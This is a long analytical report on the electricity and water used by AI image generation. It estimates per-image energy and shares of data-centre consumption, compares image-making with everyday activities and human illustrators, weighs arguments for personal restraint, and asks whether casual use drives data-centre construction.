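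The upper figure of 2 litres per image is much harder to defend. At the US average of 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, an image would have to use about 480 Wh to consume that much water, which is more than the UN University's estimate for a complex video. If every image took 2 litres, the water for the number of images the article counts would fill almost 10,000 pools instead of 200.

### Images compared with ChatGPT's text

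UN University estimates that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses 383 GWh a year to answer them, or 0.42 Wh each. Its June 2026 press release gives no date for the prompt count, so the count is at least three months older than OpenAI's image count and may be much older. The prompt count may also include requests for images, and the image count includes API traffic from outside ChatGPT.

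With those reservations, people make roughly one image for every six text prompts. In the middle scenario, images use 450 GWh a year, slightly more than text. They use about an eighth as much as text in the low scenario and four times as much in the high scenario. Images and text use the same amount of energy overall if each image takes about 2.5 Wh. That threshold is higher if text traffic has grown since the prompts were counted.

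Image generation could account for a large part of the energy behind everyday ChatGPT use and still be a very small part of what data centres consume, because chatbot text is also a small part. Ritchie relays a calculation from the IEA's research that assumes people worldwide send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day, four times ChatGPT's reported number, and that each query uses 1 Wh, which is a high estimate. The total would be 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

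Ritchie calls the other 98% a puzzle, since companies don't disclose what their AI computing is for. She suggests image and video generation as one explanation but has no figures for either. Judging by OpenAI's count, images don't explain much of it. Even at 10 Wh each, OpenAI's images would account for about 1% of the 155 TWh. To account for the whole 98% at 2.9 Wh per image, people would have to make about a trillion images a week, more than 300 times OpenAI's September count.

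Ritchie thinks AI that runs in the background, such as in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, is a more plausible explanation. She adds that business use is growing too. Training accounts for some of the rest. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) points to future growth from new kinds of use such as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use far more energy per request than simple text.

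### How many images would reach 1%

One per cent of data-centre electricity in 2025 was 4.85 TWh. The number of images needed to use that much depends on the scenario:

| Energy per image | Images per week to reach 1% | Compared with OpenAI's September count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh | 311 billion | 104 times |
| 2.9 Wh | 32 billion | 11 times |
| 10 Wh | 9.3 billion | 3 times |

In the middle scenario, everyone on Earth would have to make about four images a week, or roughly 32 billion in total. That is far above current use but conceivable. OpenAI's daily rate rose 5.5-fold in the 17 months after the Ghibli trend, doubling about every seven months. If it kept doubling at that pace from 4 billion images a week in November 2026, it would pass 32 billion a week in the second half of 2028.

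This projection probably overstates the growth in energy use. Some of the past increase came from adding the API, and generators may become more efficient. The 1% threshold should also rise, because the IEA expects data-centre electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Still, the share may not stay as small as it is in 2026.

### What could raise the total

**Overhead and training.** The 2.9 Wh in the middle scenario covers the computer but leaves out cooling and most spare capacity. Multiplying by 1.7, the ratio of Google's full energy count for text to its count for AI chips alone, gives 4.9 Wh per image and 770 GWh a year, or 0.16% of data-centre electricity. This correction is generous because the 2.9 Wh already includes processors and memory. The UN University attributes 80% to 90% of AI's energy use to inference. If that split applies to image models, including training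 would raise the total by 11% to 25%.

**Retries.** Someone who makes five portraits and keeps one has used the energy for all five. OpenAI's count most likely includes every image its models generate, kept or not. If so, the 3 billion already includes retries, and multiplying it by five would count them twice. But OpenAI hasn't defined the count. If it covered only finished pictures and each took five attempts, the middle scenario would rise to 2.3 TWh, or about 0.5% of data-centre electricity.

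Product design could also increase the number of attempts. Images 2.5, from OpenAI, added the ability to request edits by placing comments directly on a picture, and to share the prompt with an image so others can make their own version. Each edit or new version normally requires another run of the model.

Doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the energy a typical diffusion model uses to make it. If every image in the middle scenario were that much larger, the total would be 1.8 TWh, or 0.4%. A general move to larger images could therefore add more energy use than several years of viral trends the size of the Ghibli one.

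If models reasoned before drawing every image, and that reasoning took as much energy as a hard science question did in the tests by Chung and colleagues (1.28 Wh), the middle scenario would rise to about 650 GWh a year, or 0.13%.

An agent that searches the web, plans a design and checks its own work could use far more energy. Ritchie assumes 100 Wh for a demanding agentic request, after doubling the chip energy to account for the rest of the data centre. If one image in twenty came from such a request, the average energy per image would rise by 5 Wh, which is more than the image itself takes in the middle scenario. If every image did, the total would be about 16 TWh, or more than 3% of data-centre electricity. That is very unlikely for selfies, because complex agentic tasks can take 15 minutes or longer and people expect a portrait within a minute or two.

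**Other providers.** OpenAI's November count and the higher of the two Google rates add up to about 5.4 billion images a week. Adobe would add a little. According to EliteContentMarketer, users of its Firefly tools made 24 billion "assets" between the launch in March 2023 and June 2025, or about 200 million a week, but that count also includes video, audio and vector graphics. The sum leaves out Midjourney, Meta, xAI, Chinese services and people who run open models at home, and there is no reliable way to estimate their output.

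If the missing providers make as many images as OpenAI, Google and Adobe combined, people are making about 11 billion images a week. These would use 0.3% of data-centre electricity in the middle scenario and 1.2% in the high one. Image generation could therefore already have passed 1%, but only if the missing providers are about that large and the average image takes around 10 Wh. Such a high average is less likely because evidence suggests that most Gemini images come from the basic model.

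The UN University estimates that one complex video clip uses about 415 Wh, as much as 143 images in the middle scenario. At that rate, three million clips a day would use as much energy as all of OpenAI's image generation in September 2026, and 32 million a day would use 1% of data-centre electricity. Coignion and colleagues estimate about 100 Wh per clip, which would raise the number needed to reach 1% to 133 million a day.

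None of the company counts shows how many videos people make. Pichai reported that Google had put its invisible watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos combined over three years. At the same event, Google announced that its new video model, Gemini Omni Flash, would be available in the Gemini app and on YouTube Shorts, where many people make clips for fun. If Gemini's users made one complex clip for every five images, the clips would use about 29 times as much energy as the images, or nearly 1% of data-centre electricity.

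## Comparisons with other activities and the case for personal restraint

For someone deciding whether to make another AI portrait, a comparison with boiling a kettle or driving a car is easier to grasp and more useful than a share of the world's data-centre electricity. It can show how much energy the portrait uses, but not whether the portrait is worth that energy.

### A heavy user's year

Someone who makes 1,000 AI images in a year makes far more than average. *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use* (Innes, 2026) reports roughly 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI's September 2026 count works out to about 170 images a year for each of them, and that count includes API images made outside ChatGPT.

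Generating 1,000 images at 2.9 Wh each takes 2.9 kWh. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average American uses 4,437 kWh of electricity at home each year, so the images would equal 0.07% of that. In India, where home use is about 349 kWh per person, they would equal 0.8%.

| Activity | Amount equivalent to 1,000 images |
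|---|---|
| One American's home electricity | 6 hours |
| One person's home electricity in India | 3 days |
| Gaming on a 200-watt desktop computer | 14.5 hours |
| Gaming on a 500-watt computer | 6 hours |
| Boiling a full kettle | Up to 29 times |
| Driving a petrol car | 3 miles |
| Complex AI video clips, at the UN University's 415 Wh | 7 clips |

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) gives 200 watts as a typical figure for a desktop computer, while the 500 watts for a powerful gaming machine is an assumption. *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (Innes, 2025) gives the kettle figure of "more than 100 watt-hours" per boil. The drive and the images are matched by carbon emissions rather than energy. Generating 1,000 images emits about 1.1 kg of carbon dioxide at the US grid average of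 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour, and the driving comparison by Luccioni and colleagues implies about 0.39 kg per mile.

At 10 Wh per image, the year's images would use as much energy as 20 hours of an American's home electricity or a ten-mile drive. The electricity would still cost little. Masley, as quoted by his critic Belshaw, puts the price of 3 Wh in Washington, DC, at $0.00051. At that rate, 1,000 images at 2.9 Wh each would cost about 50 cents.

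The water equivalent is 28.6 litres at the UN University's world average for power stations, or 12 litres at the US average that includes on-site cooling. Ren and colleagues put an American's water consumption at home at 43 litres a day, so the images are equivalent to between 7 and 16 hours of home consumption. Willison cites Masley's figure of 422 gallons (1,600 litres) a day, which includes the water used to produce food and goods. By that count, 28.6 litres is less than half an hour's consumption.

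By contrast, someone who makes one complex AI video clip a day would use about 150 kWh a year, equivalent to 3.4% of the average American's home electricity use and 43% of the average Indian's.

The choice of comparison affects how large the same amount of energy seems. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) reports the UN University's comparison with an efficient light bulb, which could run for two and a half minutes on the energy used for a text reply and for 42 hours on that used for a complex video. Those figures imply a bulb of about 10 watts. The energy used for the heavy user's images could run it continuously for 12 days, which sounds like more than the equivalent six hours of home electricity.

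Comparisons with other activities can influence people even when the amounts are small. Paludan and colleagues cite an experiment that expressed generative AI's energy use as hours of YouTube. Most participants then wanted to redo their work with lower settings for early drafts.

### AI images and human illustrators

Tomlinson and colleagues compared AI images with the human work they might replace. They calculated in *Scientific Reports* that producing an image with AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less carbon dioxide equivalent than having a person illustrate it.

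The estimate for Midjourney is based on a remark by its chief executive, David Holz, that an image might take 5, 10 or 50 petaoperations (thousand trillion calculations). It uses the highest number and assumes an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.25 petaoperations a second at 400 watts. The chip would need 40 seconds and about 4.5 Wh per image, which the estimate converts to 1.9 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

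Their figure for DALL·E 2 is weaker. They assumed that an image produced the same 2.2 grams as a ChatGPT query because they believed both systems relied on GPT-3. But DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model, so a text query is a poor proxy for an image.

The estimate for a human illustrator assumes 3.2 hours of work, based on an average project price of $200 and an average hourly rate of $62.50. The illustration is then attributed 3.2 hours' share of an average person's total annual emissions, which is 5,500 grams for an American and 690 grams for someone in India.

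Critics objected to using the artist's whole living footprint. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, Stefan Pauliuk noted that a person's annual emissions include holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have little to do with drawing. Sasha Luccioni, who led the 2023 bench study, made a similar objection in VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans*. Pauliuk still expected AI to do much better per unit of output.

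Three of the four original researchers, Tomlinson, Black and Torrance, replied in the later paper, which they wrote with Ren and which covers only text. They and Ren argue that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life but pays a salary that supports all of it, so environmental accounting should also cover the whole life. They also used a narrower count, which for carbon included only a person's share of emissions from electricity generation, 4.2 tonnes a year in the United States.

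Applying that narrower count to an illustration, along with the original paper's figures for the artist's computer alone, gives a wide range of ratios:

| What the human side includes | Grams per illustration | Ratio to Midjourney's 1.9 g |
|---|---|---|
| All emissions of an average American | 5,500 | 2,900 |
| Electricity-related emissions of an average American | 1,500 | 800 |
| A desktop computer for 3.2 hours | 280 | 150 |
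| A laptop for 3.2 hours | 100 | 50 |

The salary argument is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for emissions, but it does not show that using AI would reduce them. An illustrator who loses a commission still has to eat and heat a home. The electricity used by the illustrator's computer is a better measure of the emissions a drawing adds, and by that measure generating an AI image still produces far lower emissions if one attempt is enough.

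One attempt often isn't enough. Pauliuk objected that people generate many AI images and choose one, so one AI image does not replace one human image. The architecture students whom Paludan and colleagues cite wrote about 39 prompts in 80 minutes. At one Midjourney image per prompt, their images would emit 74 grams of CO2e and a laptop for the session another 42 grams, which together slightly exceed the emissions from the illustrator's laptop. Designing a whole cultural centre is a demanding case, but it shows how repeated attempts can remove AI's advantage.

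*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found the opposite for programming. It used tasks from programming contests and counted repeated queries, including those made after a person supplied a hint. The AI-assisted work had 20 to 44 times the carbon footprint of the manual work. Neither result represents AI work in general.

Generating casual images usually adds to what people would have done anyway, or replaces another pastime such as scrolling through social media. Few people would have commissioned a 1980s-style portrait of themselves if ChatGPT had been unavailable, so the comparison with an illustrator is mostly irrelevant to these images.

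### The argument that personal use is too small to matter

Andy Masley makes the best-known case against worrying about personal use in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*. He estimates that an average chatbot prompt causes less than 1/150,000th of an average American's daily emissions, including training, hardware and idle chips, and that about 1,000 prompts would raise a day's emissions by 1%. Reading the answers would take six and a half hours, during which the person would not be driving or doing other things that use more energy.

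These figures are for text. Generating an image with 2.9 Wh of electricity from the average US grid emits about 1.1 grams of carbon dioxide, roughly four times Masley's upper limit for a prompt. It would take about 340 such images to raise an American's daily emissions by 1%, so his conclusion holds for someone who makes a few portraits. Two or three complex video clips would raise daily emissions by the same amount.

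Masley's argument about time is less convincing. Heating, refrigeration and public services continue while someone uses a chatbot, so an hour online does not cancel an hour of average emissions. The comparison with an illustrator's footprint has the same problem. Masley also offers no data on what people would otherwise do with the time, and a generator that returns eight images at once takes little time to use.

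Masley agrees that small amounts add up in absolute terms, but argues that this doesn't make them a larger share of the whole. If chatbots cause 1/100,000th of each person's emissions, they probably cause about 1/100,000th of the world's. He compares personal use to buying a candy bar, which isn't extravagant just because people worldwide spend tens of billions of dollars on candy.

Comparing image generation with other activities is a sound reply if the question is where to cut first. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each boiled one fewer full kettle a week, they would save about 4.7 TWh a year, ten times the middle estimate for all of OpenAI's images. Masley wrote *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* for readers who are trying to reduce their own emissions, and worries that attention to AI use distracts people from larger savings.

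Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, reached the same conclusion about personal use of language models. Willison (2025) quotes her as writing that she had "stopped worrying about it" after looking at the data. She thought many climate-conscious people felt guilty about using ChatGPT and judged others for using it.

### The argument from totals and habits

Innes, who works on digital sustainability at Jisc, a non-profit that supports British universities and colleges, accepts the arithmetic for a single prompt. But he objected in August 2026 that "negligible" describes one prompt, not the total. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would use about 600 megawatt-hours a day, not counting other chatbots or any images and videos.

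That is a fair correction to anyone who dismisses the total because the figure per prompt is small. But Innes overstates the scale when he describes a couple of billion people each sending "a hundred or so" prompts a day. By his own figures, the average weekly user sends about three. Two billion people sending a hundred each would produce 200 billion prompts a day, 80 times ChatGPT's reported traffic.

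In 2025, Innes argued that university staff should not feel guilty about using AI. He warned of "green shifting", in which responsibility moves from companies to their customers, and called for regulation and energy reporting. People can agree with him and still be concerned about AI's total energy and water use, because high use can be a reason to regulate companies without being a reason to blame users.

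Others also separate individual use from infrastructure growth. Taylor-Watt, in *Contextualising AI assistants' environmental impact*, calls them "different equations", and Gilbert (2025) wants more transparency from companies and less attention to personal use. How much casual use drives infrastructure construction is a separate question about investment.

Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University report, asks individuals to cut back. "The cleanest form of AI use is no use," he told the Associated Press in the article carried by ABC News. Pare (2026) interviewed him under the headline *Is it really necessary to generate another image?* The report's reasoning, as quoted by the Mail & Guardian, is that every prompt and image "accumulates when multiplied by billions of users".

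Luccioni bases her case for restraint on habit. She told the Associated Press that AI use was "one other thing among many" to consider, and that someone who recycles and eats vegan food but has ChatGPT do multiplication is going "against the trend". Skipping a picture is also much easier than replacing a boiler, so it can be sensible even if it saves little. Nobody in this dispute offers evidence that restraint with AI leads people to make larger savings elsewhere or distracts them from doing so.

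Some of the practical advice suits text better than images. Madani and other experts recommended concise prompts, but Bertazzini and colleagues found that prompt length had no significant effect on the energy their image generators used. Making fewer versions or smaller pictures would save more energy. Users don't always get to choose whether to use generative AI. Luccioni complained of a "bait-and-switch" in which companies add it to tools that people already use.

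### Whether an amusing image is worth its cost

Masley and his critics often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions. Whether one person's use is large depends on the energy per image, the number of images and what else that person consumes. For still images, the answer is fairly certain to be no, even without the missing company data. For 1,000 images to equal 5% of an average American's annual home electricity use, each would have to take about 220 Wh, far more than any bench measurement of a still image.

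Whether everyone's combined use is large depends on the number of images made worldwide and the mean energy per image, both of which are less certain. It also depends on what the total is compared with. In the middle scenario, OpenAI's images for a year use about 0.09% of data-centre electricity, which is as much as about 100,000 Americans or 1.3 million people in India use at home.

Neither calculation can determine whether an amusing picture is worth making. Tag calls the caricature request "trivial", and Mirjalili (2026), in *How to use AI more sensibly*, worries that "small and unnecessary requests" add up. Both descriptions are value judgments. A selfie and a product photo generated with the same model and settings use the same electricity, so calling one frivolous is a claim about how much people's amusement should count.

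Evidence can still inform that judgment by showing how much energy and water it takes to make the picture, whether people enjoy it, what they would otherwise have done, and who bears the environmental burden. People in a district short of water may reasonably value a stranger's caricature less than the stranger does.

*Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) criticises the promotion of AI images as a fun pastime with "no material impact". It also cites a call to end "digital exceptionalism", the habit of excusing digital technology's environmental costs because its products are supposedly valuable. The criticism of the marketing is right, since the impact isn't zero, but the same standard should apply to other amusements. An hour of gaming on a 200-watt computer uses as much electricity as generating about 70 images at 2.9 Wh each. Someone who objects to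 AI images but not gaming needs a reason other than energy use, such as the effect on working artists.

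## Whether casual use drives data-centre construction

Companies base data-centre construction on the demand they expect over several years, and casual image generation could raise that demand in several ways. A viral trend can overload the chips a company already has. Image tools can attract users and so help a company raise money for construction. Cheaper images can also lead people to make so many more that total energy use rises. A rough estimate from what OpenAI publishes suggests that images probably use at most a few per cent of its capacity, while research, coding and business use account for far more of its growth. The effect of image tools on investment is harder to measure.

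### The March 2025 chip shortage

Two days after OpenAI released its GPT-4o image generator, the company was short of chips. "Our GPUs are melting," Sam Altman posted. Nolan reported that Altman said OpenAI would limit image requests while it made the generator more efficient, and that free users would soon get three images a day. Paying customers also ran into limits, and one subscriber in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* describes having to wait about five minutes before making another picture. Windows Central's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT images 4x faster and easier on the eyes* (2025) reports that ChatGPT at one point gained more than a million users in under an hour.

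Generating images during the trend took little electricity compared with OpenAI's existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres as about 600 MW at the end of 2024. At 2.9 Wh each, the 78 million images people made each day would have drawn about 9 MW on average, less than 2% of that capacity. At 10 Wh each, they would have drawn about 5%.

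A load that small could still overwhelm the image service, because most of OpenAI's chips were probably in use for research, training and text. Requests also bunch together at certain hours, so the peak load was higher than the average. The count also excludes images people wanted but couldn't make because of the limits.

A company can deal with this kind of shortage in days by making people wait, capping free use, speeding up the model or borrowing chips from other work. The borrowed chips already have power and cooling. A new data centre or power station takes years to build, by which time a craze like the Ghibli one is long over, and it only makes sense if the company expects to use it for years afterwards. The March episode is good evidence that casual use can fill the chips set aside for it, but not that such use requires new power plants.

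Casual images could still affect construction more slowly. If a company's chips are always busy, every image delays some other job, and a long enough queue gives the company a reason to order more chips. On this reasoning, images contribute to construction roughly in proportion to the chip time they use. A bad launch might also persuade a company to keep more capacity in reserve. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the market research firm eMarketer, told GZERO Media that OpenAI can often overestimate how well it can support new features, unlike bigger companies such as Google.

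### How much of OpenAI's capacity images use

By November 2026, OpenAI's count had reached 4 billion images a week, but its data-centre capacity had also grown. It was 1.9 GW (1,900 MW) at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. The table compares the average load of 4 billion images a week with the 2025 capacity and with 5.5 GW, the midpoint of the forecasts.

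| Energy per image | Average load | Share of 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | Share of 5.5 GW (forecast, end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh | 7 MW | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2.9 Wh | 69 MW | 4% | 1.3% |
| 10 Wh | 238 MW | 13% | 4% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the image count and the forecast are only weeks apart. The load isn't trivial in absolute terms, since 69 MW would power about 55,000 average American homes by Epoch AI's conversion.

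These shares could be too low because OpenAI needs enough chips for its busiest hours. If those hours require three times the average number of chips, the middle figure rises from 1.3% to 3.8%. The shares could also be slightly too high. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on servers that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total, and the image count may include some of that traffic.

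Data-centre construction depends more on the increase in electricity demand than on its level. If each image takes 2.9 Wh, the average load from OpenAI's image generation rose by about 60 MW between the Ghibli trend and November 2026. OpenAI's total capacity will have grown by 4.4 to 5.4 GW between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026 if the forecasts are right. Images would then account for about 1% of that growth, or 4% to 5% if each one takes 10 Wh.

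### What the rest of the computing is for

No company appears to publish how much of its computing goes to images as opposed to text, video and code. The best estimates divide computing into inference and research, which includes training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025 and gave a larger share to research in 2024. Most of the 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than to the training runs that produced finished models.

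Spending figures support the even split. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Media reports put its total 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, so research would be about 56% of it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, a similar split of 60% to 40%.

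If OpenAI still used half of its capacity for inference at the end of 2026, image generation would use about 2.5% of that half in the middle scenario and 9% in the high one. The rest would go to chat, coding, agents and other customer uses.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. About half of Meta's goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Epoch AI lists image and audio generation among the likely uses of the remaining computing, along with smaller chatbots, biology and robotics, but gives no amounts. Image services outside the largest companies could therefore be using more than OpenAI's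 figures suggest.

Rental prices are the strongest evidence about what caused the chip shortage of 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, because demand for their models grew very rapidly, "particularly for coding and agentic tasks". Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It then agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic first became popular for its coding tools, so chips would probably have become scarce in 2026 even without casual image generation.

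OpenAI describes its plans in similar terms. On the day it announced Images 2.5, its finance chief explained what the company's computing is for in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). She wrote about agents, software, business customers and scientific research, but did not mention images. This is weaker evidence than the spending figures, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to emphasise the customers who pay the most.

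Much of the construction is for demand that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Using 12 GW to generate images at 2.9 Wh each would produce almost 700 billion a week, about 174 times the November count. The forecast only makes sense if OpenAI expects far more demand for other kinds of work. The forecast could be wrong, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that AI investment, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, will keep growing quickly.

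### The closure of Sora

In March 2026, OpenAI closed Sora, a popular casual video app it had launched six months earlier, in favour of other plans for the same chips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora "was consuming significant compute" and that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products that use a lot of computing power.

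The Sora app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen by 45% by January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws partly on The Wall Street Journal, reports that daily users peaked at around a million and soon dropped to less than half that, and that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. If the loss and the lower user count describe the same period, OpenAI was losing more than $2 a day on each active user, or over $60 a month. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included a limited number of Sora clips, cost $20 a month.

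Before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it had reportedly reassigned Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The company also turned down the Sora team's proposal to train a new video generator for use inside ChatGPT because of the cost. It scheduled the app to close on 26 April and the developer version on 24 September.

Computing was only one reason for the closure. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also mentions copyright claims, unauthorised videos of public figures and a possible share sale. A week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Sora 2 Pro had also fallen to 19th place in a public ranking of video models.

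The closure is still the clearest example of how a company rations scarce chips. OpenAI gave them to work it expected to make money, and they did not sit idle after casual video-making fell sharply. If people suddenly stopped making casual images, the chips would probably go to other work in the same way, and OpenAI's electricity use might hardly change in the short run. Over several years, lower demand could lead the company to order somewhat fewer chips.

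OpenAI's image generator would stay in ChatGPT, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, and four weeks later the company released Images 2.0. A picture takes far less computing than a video clip, so the image generator was cheaper to keep. OpenAI may also have valued it as a way to attract users.

### Image launches and user growth

ChatGPT gained many users after the Ghibli trend. Pandey (2025), in *MMM*, a report from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, found that the app passed 200 million weekly users for the first time in the week of the launch. A year later, the release of Images 2.0 had a much smaller effect. India TV's *India becomes biggest market for ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower and the web-traffic firm Similarweb, first reported by TechCrunch.

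| Change from the week before | GPT-4o images, week of 31 March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| App downloads | +216% | +11% |
| Active users | +27% (weekly users) | About +1% (daily users) |
| Website visits | Not given | +1.6% |

In-app revenue also rose by 19% around the 2025 launch. The two rows for users measure slightly different things, and 1% of a service's more than 900 million weekly users could still be millions of people, but the difference is large. By 2026 a better image generator was no longer a novelty, and most people who wanted one already had it.

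The response to ChatGPT Images 2.0 in 2026 varied by country. daily.dev's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India* reports that downloads grew by as much as 79% in some emerging markets, including Pakistan, Vietnam and Indonesia. Apeejay News puts launch-week downloads at nearly 5 million in India and around 2 million in the United States, but daily users in India rose by only about 3.4%.

On 1 May OpenAI posted that image use had risen by more than 50% in a few weeks and that "nearly 60% of daily users are newly logged-in users". LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* (2026) treats these as new users, but someone who is newly logged in may have used ChatGPT for months without an account. If the number of daily ChatGPT users grew by about 1%, the 60% can't refer to all of them. It probably refers to people who use the image generator. Together, the figures suggest that Images 2.0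 mostly led existing users to make more pictures.

Google may have gained more users from image generation. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reports that Gemini's monthly users grew from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October, and that Google released Nano Banana in August. The growth coincided with the release, but the figures don't show how many people came to make images. Some of them may already have been ChatGPT users.

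Before Images 2.0 came out, The Information's *OpenAI Takes Aim at Google with New Image Model* suggested that the model could help ChatGPT reach a billion weekly users. OpenAI had hoped to get there by the end of 2025 but was stuck at around 920 million. In July 2026 it was about to reach a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Images 2.0 may have helped, but growth slowed from about 50 million additional weekly users per month between February and October 2025 to about 20 million per month between February and July 2026, even though image-making was growing quickly.

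### From users to investment

User numbers affect data-centre construction because they help a company raise money. The Next Web says the billion-user figure supports OpenAI's valuation and the argument that consumers' attention, as well as business contracts, will fund computing. If that is right, image generation could affect construction more than its own electricity use suggests, because someone who joins ChatGPT to make a 1980s portrait might stay to use it for homework or coding.

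Friar gives some support for this. People on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. She doesn't say how many joined for the image generator, or whether they stayed as long as others.

Suppose, generously, that one in ten ChatGPT users joined only because of the image tools, and that consumers use all of the half of OpenAI's computing that goes to inference. Those users would then account for about 5% of its capacity. The true figure is probably lower, because businesses and developers use a large part of that half. It could be much higher only if image tools brought in a far larger share of users, or if investors valued those users far more than their computing use would suggest.

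Advertising, one of the main ways to earn money from free users, covers little of the cost so far. ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI's president said it would spend on computing in 2026. According to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, business customers bring in more revenue and higher margins per user. They therefore give lenders and shareholders a stronger reason to provide funding.

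The closest thing to a direct link between popular image tools and a new data centre is in India. It is the largest market for Images 2.0, and by November 2026 it had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. To meet Indian demand, OpenAI has arranged for 100 MW of capacity, expandable to 1 GW, with HyperVault, a data-centre business of the Indian company TCS, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026). Images need only a small part of that capacity. In spring 2026 people in India were making at least 33 million a day with Images 2.0, which at 2.9 Wh each is an average load of 4 MW.

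ChatGPT's users in India don't yet bring in much money. OpenAI sells a plan there for less than $5 a month, and it offered a free year to people who signed up from November 2025. In EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), the head of OpenAI's Indian business describes the challenge of turning use into paid subscriptions. OpenAI is building in India partly in the hope that these users will pay later.

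### The rebound effect

Total energy use is the number of images multiplied by the energy each one takes, so if the energy per image halves and people make twice as many, the total stays the same. If they make three times as many, it rises by half. A rebound effect is the part of the increase in use that greater efficiency causes, and economists measure it against the saving they expected:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

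Suppose a service makes a million images at 2 Wh each, or 2,000 kWh in all, and a new model halves the energy per image. The expected saving is 1,000 kWh. If the change leads people to make 400,000 more images, the total is 1,400 kWh and the actual saving is 600 kWh. The rebound, which is the share of the expected saving lost to extra use, is 40%. A rebound above 100% means the more efficient model has increased total energy use.

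OpenAI's counts for 2026 supply half of the calculation. ChatGPT users were making more than 1.5 billion images a week in May, according to Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Drives 1.5B Weekly Creations* (2026). The count was 3 billion in September and 4 billion in November. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the other half, the change in energy per image, so the table tries several values:

| Change in energy per image | Total energy, May to November | Total energy, September to November |
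|---|---|---|
| None | +167% | +33% |
| 25% lower | +100% | No change |
| 50% lower | +33% | −33% |
| 75% lower | −33% | −67% |

The first column of results overstates the growth, because the May count covered only ChatGPT and the later counts include images made through OpenAI's API. The second column avoids that problem but covers only two months. If Images 2.5 cut energy per image by 50%, as it did waiting time, and everyone switched to it, total energy use fell by a third between September and November. If OpenAI got the extra speed by using more chips at once, the total probably rose.

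A rising total would not prove a rebound either, because image-making grew for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The number of ChatGPT users in India doubled between January and November. Prompt sharing also made trends easier to copy, and The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* calls it "a distribution mechanic dressed as a convenience". Images 2.0 can return several pictures for one prompt, so the number of images can rise without more requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) points to an opposite effect, since a model that reasons before it draws should make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

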